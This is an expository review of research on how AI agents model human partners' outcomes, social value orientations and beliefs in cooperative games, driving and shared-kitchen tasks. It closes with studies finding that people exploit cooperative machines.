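- Someone who gets the same reward from everything has no reason to prefer any action, so complete indifference fits whatever she does.
- Adding a constant to every reward, or changing the unit, does not affect any choice. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.
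- The situations observed may never have forced her to choose between the things the robot wants to compare.

A robot that adds its partner's outcomes to its own needs both in the same unit, but it can't learn from her behaviour how many of its points one of hers is worth. Amin and Singh consider the choice of unit superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents, which is true if the robot only has to predict what she will do. A designer could follow them in scaling every reward function so that the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1. The robot would then treat one person's mild preference for a window seat as equal to another person's terror of heights, if those were the largest differences it had seen for each of them.

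### The identification problem

A partner who cares about the agent's outcomes is even harder to model. Suppose she always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma. She may be adding the agent's outcomes to her own, or she may be entirely selfish and have different given outcomes, perhaps because she enjoys cooperating. If those given outcomes equal the sums of her and the agent's original outcomes, her effective matrix is the same in both cases, so the two explanations predict the same choices however often she plays this game.

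The partner's choices in other games can distinguish between the explanations. The table compares three partners who all expect the agent to cooperate. One adds the agent's outcome to her own. Another cares only about her own points, but counts defecting as a loss of 3 because she feels bad about it. The third counts a loss of 1.5 points for every point by which she finishes ahead of the agent. Each pair of numbers gives the partner's outcome, then the agent's.

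| If she cooperates | If she defects | Adds the outcomes | Dislikes defecting | Dislikes being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 5, 0 | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| 3, 3 | 5, 3 | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| 3, 3 | 5, 5 | defects | cooperates | defects |

All three partners cooperate in the original game, in the top row. In the middle row, defecting no longer harms the agent, so the partner who adds the outcomes defects to gain the extra 2 points. In the bottom row, defecting also gives the two parties equal outcomes, so the partner who dislikes being ahead defects too. These comparisons work only if each partner applies the same rule in every game and does not expect to meet the agent again.

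Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, used this approach on a larger scale. In their games, one person chooses between two allocations of points to both people, and the other has no say. They drew all four amounts at random from 1 to 5, which allows 625 games. The usual experiment, in which a person divides a fixed sum, is much less informative. When someone who has more gives a point away, she both helps the recipient and narrows the gap between them, so the experimenter can't tell which she wanted.

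Their model of an observer starts with a range of possible weights for the other person's motives. After each choice, it raises the probability of the weights that made the choice likely and lowers that of the rest. In one experiment, 83 people watched four computer characters and predicted their choices. The characters were utilitarian (adding the two outcomes), selfish, competitive (subtracting the other's outcome) and masochistic (lowering their own). If a character takes 2 extra points when this gives the other player 4, it can't be competitive or masochistic. If it also takes 2 extra points when this makes the other player lose 4, it can't be utilitarian, so it must be selfish.

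Real choices are less consistent. Stanley and colleagues tested the model on simulated people who chose with varying amounts of randomness. After 24 choices, its estimates of how much they valued the other player's outcome correlated at 0.89 with the true values. Over the last three rounds, the correlation was between 0.93 and 0.95 for the most consistent third of the simulated people and between 0.80 and 0.84 for the least consistent third. A robot may therefore need dozens of informative choices to learn one person's weights, and the people it works with rarely provide them in such a convenient form.

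Results from real people give a robot a better starting model of its partner than a copy of itself does. Most participants put some positive weight on a stranger's points, but valued their own about nine times as much. A weight of 1/9 is well below the 1/4 that a player needs before she has a reason to cooperate in the running prisoner's dilemma example. If such a person does cooperate, she probably has another motive, such as a dislike of being ahead. Stanley and colleagues found that their participants disliked being ahead more than being behind. The participants expected other people to dislike being behind more, so a designer who relied on intuition might well give the robot the wrong initial beliefs.

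### Choosing what to observe

A robot can help create situations that reveal what its partner stands to gain, because its own actions help determine what its partner faces. Amin and Singh proved that a learner that can rearrange the environment freely needs only a few experiments to recover a reward function as fully as behaviour allows. If it can only choose from a fixed set of environments, picking the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy.

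Another approach is to observe several people in different environments. According to *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this can sometimes identify the reward function up to a constant. But when some features of the environment, such as the weather, change regardless of what anyone does, in some cases no number of people is enough. The approach also requires the people to share a reward function, which a robot can't assume if its partners differ in how much they care about others.

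*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that creates situations in which one person's actions reveal their goal. It looks for critical decision points, where people with different goals would do different things next. For example, two cooks making different soups may both start by chopping onions, but they will then reach for different ingredients. The robot plans several moves ahead and weighs progress on the task against what it would learn. In a cooking task and a game of hide-and-seek, both in simulation and on real robots, it identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the strategies it was compared with. However, identifying a partner's goal leaves out other parts of their outcomes, such as how much a cook minds waiting for the stove.

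A robot can get some of that information by asking people to compare outcomes. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) describes a method in which a robot learns how its control settings affect a person and, at the same time, how much she values those effects. The robot designs its questions to improve both estimates, then chooses the settings she should like best. Because the two estimates are separate, it can reuse its estimate of her preferences when the task changes.

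The robot may also need to know how its partner feels about the people she is with. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) counts both physical effort and discomfort against a joint action, and the discomfort depends on the relationship. If two people squeeze onto a small bench, they may be close friends, or the next bench may be too far away. If a colleague walks to the far bench to avoid squeezing in, a robot that leaves out discomfort will misread her choice and may conclude that she enjoys walking.

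### Estimating orientation on the road

Drivers reveal something about their preferences when they let another car in or close the gap. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, estimated drivers' social value orientations from such behaviour. They first used inverse reinforcement learning to recover reward functions from recordings of traffic on US Highway 101. They then modelled each driver as maximising a weighted sum of her own reward and the other driver's. An angle representing her orientation set the weights, and they calculated the path she would take at various angles. They chose the angle whose path best matched her actual movements and updated this estimate as she drove.

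They tested the predictions on 92 merges. The table gives each method's error relative to a baseline that treated other cars as obstacles staying in their lanes.

| Prediction method | Relative squared error |
|---|---|
| **Other cars as obstacles** | 1.000 |
| **Interacting drivers, all selfish** | 0.947 |
| **Best fixed angle for each interaction** | 0.821 |
| **Angle updated during the interaction** | 0.753 |

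The reported 25 per cent reduction is relative to the baseline. Updating the angle reduced the error by about 20 per cent compared with a model of selfish drivers who respond to one another. The gain is substantial, but part of it may come from having a number that the program can adjust as it observes each driver. An adjustable estimate of how hurried each driver is might also have improved the predictions.

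The same ambiguity affects their finding that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of. A merging driver is running out of road, so she may have more to lose by waiting. If the recovered rewards understate that loss, she will appear to care less about others than she does. In one merge, the second driver's estimated angle indicated selfishness at first, became more prosocial a few seconds later as she opened a gap, and indicated selfishness again once the other car had merged. Her concern for the other driver seems unlikely to have changed that quickly. The angle probably reflects whether she is giving way at the time more than it reflects her character.

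Schwarting and colleagues also found that they could estimate an angle only while two cars strongly affected each other. In a simulated merge, the other driver's true angle was 80°. The estimate was poor before the cars interacted, quickly approached 80° during the merge, and drifted away afterwards. If nothing a driver does affects the other car's outcome, the driver will make the same choice whatever weight they give that outcome. The slider question where one's own share never changes has the same limitation, with the roles reversed. A robot therefore can't learn how considerate its partner is by watching her when she works alone.

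*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates a similar angle from people's movements in a computer game. The 96 participants played in pairs, for a total of 3,456 encounters. In each encounter, one player controlled a pedestrian and the other a car, and both tried to cross a junction first without a collision. A player's angle compares the other player's progress with the player's own, including the player's current speed. In smooth encounters, the two angles soon added up to about 90°, as one player went ahead and the other gave way. Before collisions, the sum stayed below 90°.

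This angle describes the players' behaviour but not their reasons for it. A pedestrian who slows down out of politeness gets the same angle as one who slows down because she is distracted. The players' average speeds also appear to cancel out of the sum, leaving it below 90° when the pair are moving faster than usual and above 90° when they are moving more slowly. The sum could therefore warn of a collision without measuring either player's concern for the other.

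Yang and colleagues gave a language model three principles drawn from these encounters: keep the outcome predictable, balance the two angles, and respect whichever party has the advantage. They trained a faster program to imitate the model's decisions and had it play with people. These human-program pairs scored nearly four times as much as pairs using a version without the principles, and 43 per cent more than pairs of people. But they scored only 12 per cent more than pairs using a version that was simply told to put avoiding collisions first. Caution alone could therefore have produced most of the improvement, without any estimate of the partner's orientation.

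A program can recover the partner's rewards more fully if the partner is also a program that behaves as the method expects. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) describes a simulated crossing in which the total rewards calculated for the robot and the simulated human approached their true values. After about 100 rounds of learning, both usually reached their destinations and rarely collided. Rewards calculated for a real pedestrian could not be checked in this way, because there are no true values to compare them with.

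### Reading outcomes from emotions

People also react emotionally to outcomes, which gives an observer evidence that their choices don't provide. According to appraisal theories, an emotion arises from how a person judges an event against her goals. She feels joy when an outcome serves her goals and sadness when it obstructs them. She feels anger if she blames someone else for a bad outcome, and regret if she blames herself. An observer who knows what happened and sees the emotion can therefore work backwards to infer her goals. De Melo, Carnevale and colleagues (2014), in *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making*, call this reverse appraisal, and they tested whether people do it.

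In their first experiment, 40 people played 25 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with an animated character called Ethan, who always defected in the first round and then copied the participant's previous move. For half of the participants, Ethan smiled after mutual cooperation and showed regret after exploiting them. For the other half, he swapped the two expressions. People cooperated in 45 per cent of rounds with the first version and 24 per cent with the second, even though both followed the same strategy.

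The second experiment tested whether people were responding to what the expressions implied about Ethan's view of the outcome. De Melo and colleagues asked 926 people to imagine a round of the game and watch his reaction. He showed an emotion on his face, stated the corresponding judgement in text, did both or did neither. For joy, he wrote "I like this outcome". For regret, he wrote that he did not like the outcome and blamed himself for it. Participants then rated how likely he was to cooperate next, from 1 to 7.

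| | Face | Text | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Joy after mutual cooperation** | 4.93 | 4.68 | 4.50 | 3.70 |
| **Regret after mutual cooperation** | 2.90 | 2.44 | 2.65 | 3.98 |
| **Joy after exploiting the participant** | 2.67 | 2.98 | 2.86 | 2.91 |
| **Regret after exploiting the participant** | 4.63 | 5.02 | 5.16 | 3.21 |

Faces and text had similar effects, which suggests that people treated the expressions as information about what Ethan wanted. Showing joy after he exploited a participant made no difference, perhaps because his defection had already shown that he liked the outcome. In a later experiment with 1,256 people, his expressions affected whether participants expected him to cooperate, and their beliefs about how he judged the outcome accounted for much of this effect.

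A robot could use a human partner's expressions in the same way to estimate her effective outcomes. If she looks regretful after taking 5 points and leaving the robot with none, that cell is probably worth less to her than 5. The robot can't tell from her expression how much less. The expression also doesn't fully solve the identification problem, because she may regret either the robot's loss or having defected. To tell these apart, the robot would still need to see her in a situation where her defecting does not reduce its points.

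She may also control her facial expressions. Ethan copied the participant's last move whatever expression he displayed, so his expressions were unrelated to what he would do next, yet people changed their behaviour because of them. A robot that trusted every smile or look of regret would be just as easy to mislead.

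## Theory of mind: adding beliefs and intentions to outcomes

Even a perfect partner model does not include what the partner believes, intends to do or expects of the agent. Theory of mind covers these, and they can determine the result in the stag hunt.

Suppose a human and an agent both prefer sharing a stag, worth 5 to each, to catching a hare, worth 3, and both know this. The human thinks the agent will hunt stag with probability q and, as before, stag is the better choice for her only if q is above 0.6. Last week the agent came home with a hare, so she now puts q at 0.5. Hunting stag then has an expected value of 2.5 to her, less than the 3 she would get from a hare, so she hunts hare. An agent that knows her outcomes exactly, but assumes she will pursue the one she prefers, hunts stag and gets nothing.

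If the agent then explains her choice by her outcomes alone, it will wrongly conclude that she doesn't much care for stag. It might offer her a larger share, which would have to be worth more than 6 to persuade her while q stays at 0.5. Reassuring her enough to raise q from 0.5 to just above 0.6 would also work, and the agent would keep all its meat. Reassurance can work with this partner because she has the outcomes right, whereas it was useless with the partner who mistook the stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma.

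The agent faces the same calculation as she does. It should hunt stag only if it thinks the chance that she will do so is above 3/5. Her choice depends on what she expects the agent to do, which depends on what she thinks the agent expects of her.

### From an action to a mental state

Bayesian theory of mind is a method for inferring beliefs and desires from behaviour. If an agent can predict what a person in a given state of mind would probably do, it can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, to infer the person's probable state of mind from what they do.

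In the stag hunt, the agent first lists the states of mind its partner might be in and gives each a probability. She might trust the agent and put q at 0.9, doubt it and put q at 0.3, or not care for venison and value a shared stag at only 2. The agent then works out what she would do in each state. If she trusts it, hunting stag is worth 4.5 to her, so she hunts stag. In the other two states she hunts hare. People are not perfectly consistent, so the agent assumes she does what looks best to her nine times out of ten.

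She hunts hare. The agent multiplies each starting probability by the chance that she would hunt hare in that state, then divides each product by their total, 0.50, so that the results add up to 1.

| Her state of mind | Probability before | Chance of hunting hare | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trusts the agent** | 0.50 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| **Doubts the agent** | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
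| **Doesn't care for stag** | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

Finally, the agent chooses a response. If nothing changes, the probability that she hunts stag next time is 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the agent should hunt hare. But suppose the agent can set off after the stag while she watches, before she chooses, and that this would convince her if doubt was the problem. The probability then rises to 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.1 = 0.61, which is just enough to make stag the better choice. If she still hunts hare, the probability that she doesn't care for stag rises from 0.36 to 0.84, and the agent can stop trying to persuade her.

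The method can only infer states of mind that are on the list. An agent whose list left out doubt would have attributed her choice to preference or a mistake.

### An agent that cares about its own kind

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, used this kind of inference to set how much an agent cares about others. They call their agent the Bayesian Reciprocator. With one partner, it maximises:

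effective outcome = own outcome + (probability that the partner is also a Reciprocator) × partner's outcome

With several partners, the Reciprocator adds one such term for each. The weight w was a fixed setting in earlier agents, but here it is an estimate of the partner's character that the Reciprocator updates with new evidence. The Reciprocator competes with a Selfish type, which gives others a weight of 0, and an Altruistic type, which gives everyone a weight of 1. It starts with a probability of 0.5 that a stranger is a fellow Reciprocator and divides the rest equally among the other types.

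Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player can pay 1 to give the other player 3, or keep the money. Giving changes a player's effective outcome by 3w − 1, so a Reciprocator gives when w is above 1/3, and therefore gives to strangers. Suppose that players do the opposite of what they intend one time in ten. A Reciprocator called Bob then judges a player called Alice as follows:

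| What Alice does | Reciprocator | Altruistic | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing yet** | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| **Keeps on the first move** | 17% | 8% | 75% |
| **Gives on the first move** | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| **Keeps after Bob kept** | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| **Gives after Bob kept** | 17% | 75% | 8% |

If Alice keeps the money on the first move, she is probably selfish, because a Reciprocator would have given it. Keeping it after Bob has kept does not harm her reputation, because Bob now looks selfish and even a Reciprocator would withhold the money from him. A rule that reacts only to what Alice did would treat the two refusals alike.

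To tell them apart, Bob has to know what Alice believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on without end. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this by assuming that two players who saw the same events both know that they did. Alice then believes about Bob what any onlooker would believe after seeing those events, so Bob needs to calculate her beliefs only once.

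The last row of the table shows that the Reciprocator exploits partners who are kind unconditionally. If Alice gives after Bob has kept, Bob concludes that she is probably altruistic, his weight on her outcomes falls to 0.17, and he keeps again. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe the Reciprocator as a "parochial cooperator" that values only those it recognises as its own type. It could therefore exploit a human partner who overlooked just one of its slips.

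### The tournaments

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the agent in simulated evolution, where players tend to copy the types that earn the most. They first used randomly drawn games with two or three players. In each game, one player could do nothing or choose among options that gave another player more than she lost. The number of options and the amounts changed every time, so a player could not rely on a strategy written for one game.

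In populations of ten, the Reciprocator became the most common type under these conditions:

| Setting | When the Reciprocator prevailed |
|---|---|
| **Pairs play repeatedly in private, with few errors** | at least 3 games per pair |
| **Pairs play nine games in private** | players act in error less than 30% of the time |
| **Strangers meet once while everyone watches, and may act in error** | error rates can exceed 20% |
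| **Strangers meet once while everyone watches, and may misperceive** | players misperceive less than 7.5% of the time |

Outside these limits, the Selfish type usually took over. In very short games, the Reciprocator has too little time to learn the other player's type. Misperception does more harm than mistaken action because it makes the assumption of shared knowledge false. The two players have seen different things, but each reasons as though the other saw the same.

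They then entered the Reciprocator in repeated prisoner's dilemmas against well-known strategies. These included tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, and win-stay lose-shift, which repeats a move that went well and changes one that went badly. Others always defected, always cooperated, forgave betrayals or tried to extort more than their share. The Reciprocator was the most common type at nearly every combination of settings they tried. Its cooperative rivals broke down once players erred more than 10 per cent of the time, but the Reciprocator still came out ahead at error rates of 20 to 30 per cent. It weighs a single defection against the whole history of play, so it can keep cooperating with a long-standing partner who defects once.

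Some of this advantage may have little to do with theory of mind. The Reciprocator started with a list of player types that included all those in the tournament. It also remembered the whole history of play, while the classic strategies responded only to the previous round. An agent with the same list and memory, but no model of what others believe about it, would have been a more informative comparison.

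The games were also easier than the stag hunt in one respect, because a player deciding whether to give up some of its own payoff to benefit someone else doesn't have to guess what that person is doing at the same moment. In the stag hunt, a Reciprocator that meets a stranger, with w at 0.5, should hunt stag if the stranger is more than 40 per cent likely to join in. If w rises to 1, the threshold only falls to 30 per cent. Two Reciprocators that are certain of each other's good character can therefore both keep hunting hares because each expects the other to. Their shared values rule out exploitation, but each still has to predict what the other will hunt.

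Finally, every player was a program that had access to everyone's outcomes for each option. A robot that worked with people would have to estimate those outcomes too, so it would face the identification problem again.

### Does a designer have to build it in?

In *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind*, Lim, Tio and Ong (2020) had earlier found gains from a much simpler agent. It plays a game based on the video game *Overcooked*, in which cooks share a kitchen, prepare soup and earn points for each dish they serve. The agent looks at its partner's last move and uses Bayes' rule to infer which job she is heading for. If it wants the same job and she is closer, it picks another. It considers her intentions, but not what she thinks it intends.

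Lim and colleagues compared this agent with a planner that ignored its partner's intentions. In five kitchens, replacing the planner with the theory-of-mind agent raised the team's average score per game by 122 points when the partner was a person, by 61 when the partner was another theory-of-mind agent, and by 27 when it was a planner. The gain with people was slightly less than the 150 points earned for a dish served instantly. Pairs of people still scored highest. The agent's advantage was largest in kitchens with long walks between jobs, where two cooks waste the most effort by going after the same onion.

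Lim and colleagues point out that, because both cooks value each job equally, the agent's rule amounts to leaving a job to whoever is closer. An agent that followed this rule without inferring anything might have done just as well, but they did not test one.

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) asked whether a partner model can develop without anyone designing it. They trained a neural network with a memory to cook soup alongside partners who were fast or slow at preparing ingredients and at serving. They rewarded the network only for the soup, and nothing in its design referred to partners, but it could control which of the two jobs the partner worked on.

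After training, the researchers found that a simple statistical test could read the partner's speeds from the network's memory. The test became more accurate as an episode went on, even with partners new to the network. The network also tended to give partners the job they were faster at. When the researchers swapped a partner halfway through for one with the opposite strengths, soup production recovered and the network reassigned the jobs.

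Three conditions mattered:

- Without a memory, a network performed worse, since it could not accumulate evidence about its partner.
- A network that had trained with a single partner performed worse with new ones, and its memory held less information about their speeds.
- A network that could not decide what its partner did held the least information of all, despite having trained with the full variety of partners.

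The last of these is the most surprising, because this network had just as many different partners. Information about their strengths was apparently of little use to it, so it did not learn to keep any. Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained "blind" networks that could perceive only their own position and what they were holding. These made 9.4 soups per episode on average, compared with 5.8 for a network trained with one partner and 1.1 for one without a memory.

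The network developed a record of how quickly its partner works, which is one part of a partner model but falls well short of theory of mind. In the kitchen environment, it did not need to represent what its partner believed or wanted, because the two shared one reward and the partner did whatever job the network chose. Mon-Williams and colleagues used only this environment.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) came closer to a conflict of interest in an experiment reported in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They trained neural networks on prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. Each network played half of the time against another learning network and half of the time against a simple strategy drawn at random from many. It was not told which opponent it faced and was rewarded only for its own points. The learning networks ended up cooperating with each other.

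Weis and colleagues trace this to a chain of effects. A network that meets many unknown opponents learns to work out how each one plays and adjust to it within the game. Another network can then learn to steer those adjustments and extort more than a fair share of the points. When two networks try to do this to each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation. Two comparisons support this explanation and show that the networks cooperated only when they had to find out who their opponent was. Networks that trained only with another learner ended in mutual defection, and so did networks that received a description of their opponent at the start.

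These results make it hard to argue that an agent needs an explicit theory of mind to adapt to partners or even to cooperate with them. An explicit model can still reduce the experience an agent needs. Mon-Williams and colleagues' network trained for 15 million time steps, while the Reciprocator often identified a selfish player after a few interactions, though only because its designers had specified the possible types. A designer can also read and correct an explicit belief such as "she doubts me". Without an explicit model, the designer would have to search the network's memory for that belief, and Mon-Williams and colleagues searched their network's memory only for partners' speeds.

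### When the partner is a person

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested an explicit theory of mind on people. Their agent ran on the language model GPT-4o mini and made burgers with a human partner in a shared kitchen. A separate part of the program, the theory-of-mind module, periodically reviewed what the person had done, wrote down in ordinary language what she seemed to be planning and suggested how the agent should adjust. Each of the 68 participants played three games with the module switched on and three with it off. The researchers also varied who could send messages. The table shows the average of each participant's best score:

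| Who could send messages | Module off | Module on |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | 177.2 | 180.8 |
| **Only the person** | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| **Only the agent** | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| **Both** | 163.8 | 165.0 |

The module made no significant difference to scores. Averaged over all 68 people, scores were about 0.2 points lower with it on; for comparison, the lowest-scoring burger earned 15 points. But people agreed more strongly with the statement "I feel the agent understands me" after games with the module, by about a third of a standard deviation. When they explained what made them feel understood, they mostly mentioned that the agent complemented their actions and didn't repeat work they were already doing. They paid little attention to messages, and most sent fewer than one per game.

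Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, report a similar split, but their experiment addressed a different question. A person walked to one of several workstations, and an agent had to guess which one and bring the right tool. Whenever the person moved away from a station, the agent multiplied that station's probability by 0.05, and it committed to a station once that station's probability passed 95 per cent. If only two equally likely stations are left, a single step away from one raises the other's probability to 1 / 1.05, or 95.2 per cent, which is just enough for the agent to commit.

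The agent made these inferences for all 279 participants, so the experiment cannot show whether making them helped. One group never saw which stations the agent considered possible, one group always did, and one could look by pressing a button. The groups did not differ significantly in the number of steps they needed, the time they took, their satisfaction or their mental workload, so displaying the inferences did not help.

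The evidence that people valued the display is also weak. It comes from their written comments, which Amitai and colleagues sorted into themes with ChatGPT before one of them checked the results. Among people who never saw the guesses, 36 per cent expressed confusion about the agent's behaviour, and among those who always saw them, 49 per cent described trying to influence it. This suggests the display changed how people thought about the task. But the satisfaction questionnaire, which measured more directly whether they liked the collaboration better, showed no reliable difference.

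*Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether four techniques that raise language models' scores on theory-of-mind tests also help the models in conversation. Such tests usually consist of multiple-choice questions about a story. The researchers applied the techniques to GPT-4o and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, then had the models work with simulated users. On maths, physics and moral questions, the best modified version of GPT-4o scored 83.4 per cent, compared with 83.2 for the original, and all four modified versions of Llama scored below the original. None of the techniques produced a significant gain in coding or editing either.

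Results for emotional support were somewhat better. The GPT-4o versions improved significantly on every quality that Gong and colleagues rated, though the largest overall gain in one of the two sets of conversations was only 0.21 points on scores of about 7.5. Some versions of Llama became worse on ethics. When 100 people talked to the models, the improvements were often too subtle for them to notice, whereas Zhang and colleagues' participants felt better understood.

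### Why simulated and human partners may give different results

Lim and colleagues found their largest gain from theory of mind with people, while Gong and colleagues found no gain on practical tasks with simulated users, so the results don't show that theory of mind helps only with simulated partners. Zhang and colleagues tested their module with a fixed, rule-based partner, and the team averaged 136 points with the module and 115.5 without it. They call this a significant improvement but report no significance test. With only ten games in each condition and widely varying scores, the difference is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

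Even so, the gain is likely to be smaller with people. A rule-based cook never steps aside, so any adjustment has to come from the agent. A person watches what the agent does and uses her own theory of mind to work around it, which leaves less for the agent's theory of mind to contribute. If she sees the agent carrying lettuce, she fetches the beef, and the team avoids duplicated work whether or not the agent has understood her.

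*When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) argues that good collaboration requires people and AI systems to adapt to each other, but does not require the AI system to have a theory of mind. It cites the finding that an agent's theory of mind did not significantly affect team performance. One null result is weak support for such a general claim, especially since an agent must form some estimate of what a person is doing to adapt to her.

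Speed may matter as much. In *Towards fluid human-agent collaboration*, Schröder, Heinrich and Kopp (2025) point out that people in a kitchen swap jobs constantly and without discussion, so an agent has to infer their intentions while it is acting. Exact Bayesian calculations quickly become unmanageable in such settings because there are so many possible plans and beliefs. Zhang and colleagues' module ran only once every 75 time steps in a game of 500, so a partner might have served a beef burger before the agent inferred that she was making one. Lim and colleagues' agent made a much cruder inference, but based it on its partner's latest move.

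The way researchers measure performance can also hide a benefit. Zhang and colleagues analysed each person's best game out of three, which reduces the effect of practice but discards the games that went badly. A module that mostly prevented bad games would barely change the best score. The kitchen in their game also allowed a person to make burgers alone, so a misunderstanding did not have to do much harm.

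Inferring a partner's intentions most plausibly helps when the inference arrives in time to change a choice and a wrong choice would make the outcome much worse. This fits Lim and colleagues' finding of larger gains in kitchens with long walks, and Mon-Williams and colleagues' finding that networks tracked their partners' strengths when they could act on that information. A proper test would run the same agent with people and with simulated partners in the same kitchen, while varying how much a misunderstanding worsens the outcome.

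All these practical tasks also gave the two partners a common goal, so neither had to worry that the other would gain by letting them down. Feeling understood may matter more in a stag hunt. If it raised the doubtful hunter's estimate of q from 0.5 to 0.65, she would expect 3.25 from hunting stag and would switch from hare. Each hunter would then get 5 instead of 3, provided the agent also hunted stag. If it hunted hare, she would get nothing.

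## What people take a machine's outcomes to be

An outcome matrix contains a set of numbers for each party. When both parties are people, the numbers describe what each person gains or loses. A designer can also assign numbers to a machine, but the person working with it may not believe that anyone gains those points. That person's choice can depend on who, if anyone, they think gains them.

### Who gains the machine's points

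The machine's outcomes could be its training reward. A program that is still learning changes its behaviour according to the reward it gets, so a person who wants it to cooperate later has a practical reason to care about its reward now, though only until training ends.

The numbers could also describe an owner's interest. In Razin and Feigh's example, a driver must decide whether to trust a self-driving car. The car's outcome is 30 if she trusts it and it drives well, and −50 if it fails her. They say these numbers can represent gains for the car itself or for its owners, manufacturers, designers or insurers, such as a rise in the manufacturer's share price.

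If a machine works for a person, as a shopping assistant does, she may see its outcomes as her own. Or she may think that the points it earns benefit nobody.

These readings turn the prisoner's dilemma into different games. The table shows what cooperating and defecting are worth to a woman who values other people's gains as much as her own, depending on who she thinks gains from the machine's points.

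| Who gains | If the machine cooperates | If the machine defects | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Another person, in full** | 6 or 5 | 5 or 2 | cooperates |
| **The owner, a fifth of a point for each** | 3.6 or 5 | 1 or 1.2 | defects |
| **Nobody** | 3 or 5 | 0 or 1 | defects |
| **The woman herself** | 6 or 5 | 5 or 2 | cooperates |

Her social value orientation is the same in every row. In the second row, she cares fully about the owner but still defects, because too little of what the machine gains reaches him. In the last row, she would cooperate even if she were entirely selfish.

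If an agent has watched a person with her colleagues and learned that she gives their outcomes a weight of 1, it will expect her to cooperate. But if she thinks nobody gains from the agent's points, she will defect, and an agent that cooperates with her will get 0 while she gets 5. The agent would also be wrong to conclude from her defection that she is selfish towards people.

Indifference to the machine does less harm in the stag hunt. A player who is indifferent to her partner must be at least 60 per cent sure that it will hunt stag before she does so too, up from 30 per cent if she cares about it. If she is 90 per cent sure, she still joins the machine.

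### Comparing human and machine partners

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 162 studies that compared people's responses to human and machine partners. Its meta-analysis uses 468 results from 146 of those studies. The review includes only studies in which the two kinds of partner had the same role and performed equally well, so a difference in skill should not explain the results. The table gives some of the average differences, measured in standard deviations. A negative number means a weaker response to machines.

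| Response | Difference | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prosocial behaviour** | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| **Moral engagement** | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
| **Holding the partner responsible** | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 | 12 |
| **Choices in strategic economic games** | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 | 13 |
| **Trusting behaviour** | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |

People shared less with machines than with other people in dictator games. They also felt less guilty with machines, but they trusted them about as much as they trusted people and made similar choices with both in strategic games.

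One would expect this pattern if people gave a machine's points less weight. In a dictator game, the other party makes no choice, so a person who cares less about its outcome gives less. In a strategic game, a lower weight changes her choice only if the drop crosses a threshold. Stanley and colleagues' participants gave strangers a weight of about 1/9, which is already too low for cooperation in the running prisoner's dilemma. Many people may therefore have little concern to withdraw when the partner is a machine.

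The estimate for prosocial behaviour rests on only nine studies. The studies in the meta-analysis were published between 2003 and 2024, and most covered a single encounter. No study that used generative AI met the inclusion criteria. The meta-analysis therefore provides little evidence about how people would treat an assistant they have talked to every day for a year.

### Exploiting a cooperative machine

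A person might defect on a machine because she expects it to defect, or because she doesn't mind if it loses. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues separated these explanations in *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), which reports nine experiments using four classic social dilemmas and a new game of reciprocity. Participants expected AI partners to cooperate as much as people would, but they cooperated less with AI, and only when this served their own interests. They also felt guilty about exploiting people but not AI.

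A lower weight on the machine's outcomes can explain these results, and it also explains why cooperation fell only where participants gained by defecting. Distrust cannot explain the results, because participants expected the same behaviour from both kinds of partner.

Ophelia Deroy, the study's senior author, applies the finding to traffic in *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, a press release from her university, LMU Munich. She warns that if drivers refuse to let self-driving cars in, the cars will form traffic jams of their own. If a car had learned about drivers from recordings of people merging, as Schwarting and colleagues' program did, it might wait for a gap that drivers would open only for another person.

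*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* concludes that people exploit cooperative machines in some cultures but not in others. A designer would therefore be wrong to assume that everyone gives a machine's outcomes a weight of zero, and may need to estimate that weight separately for each population.

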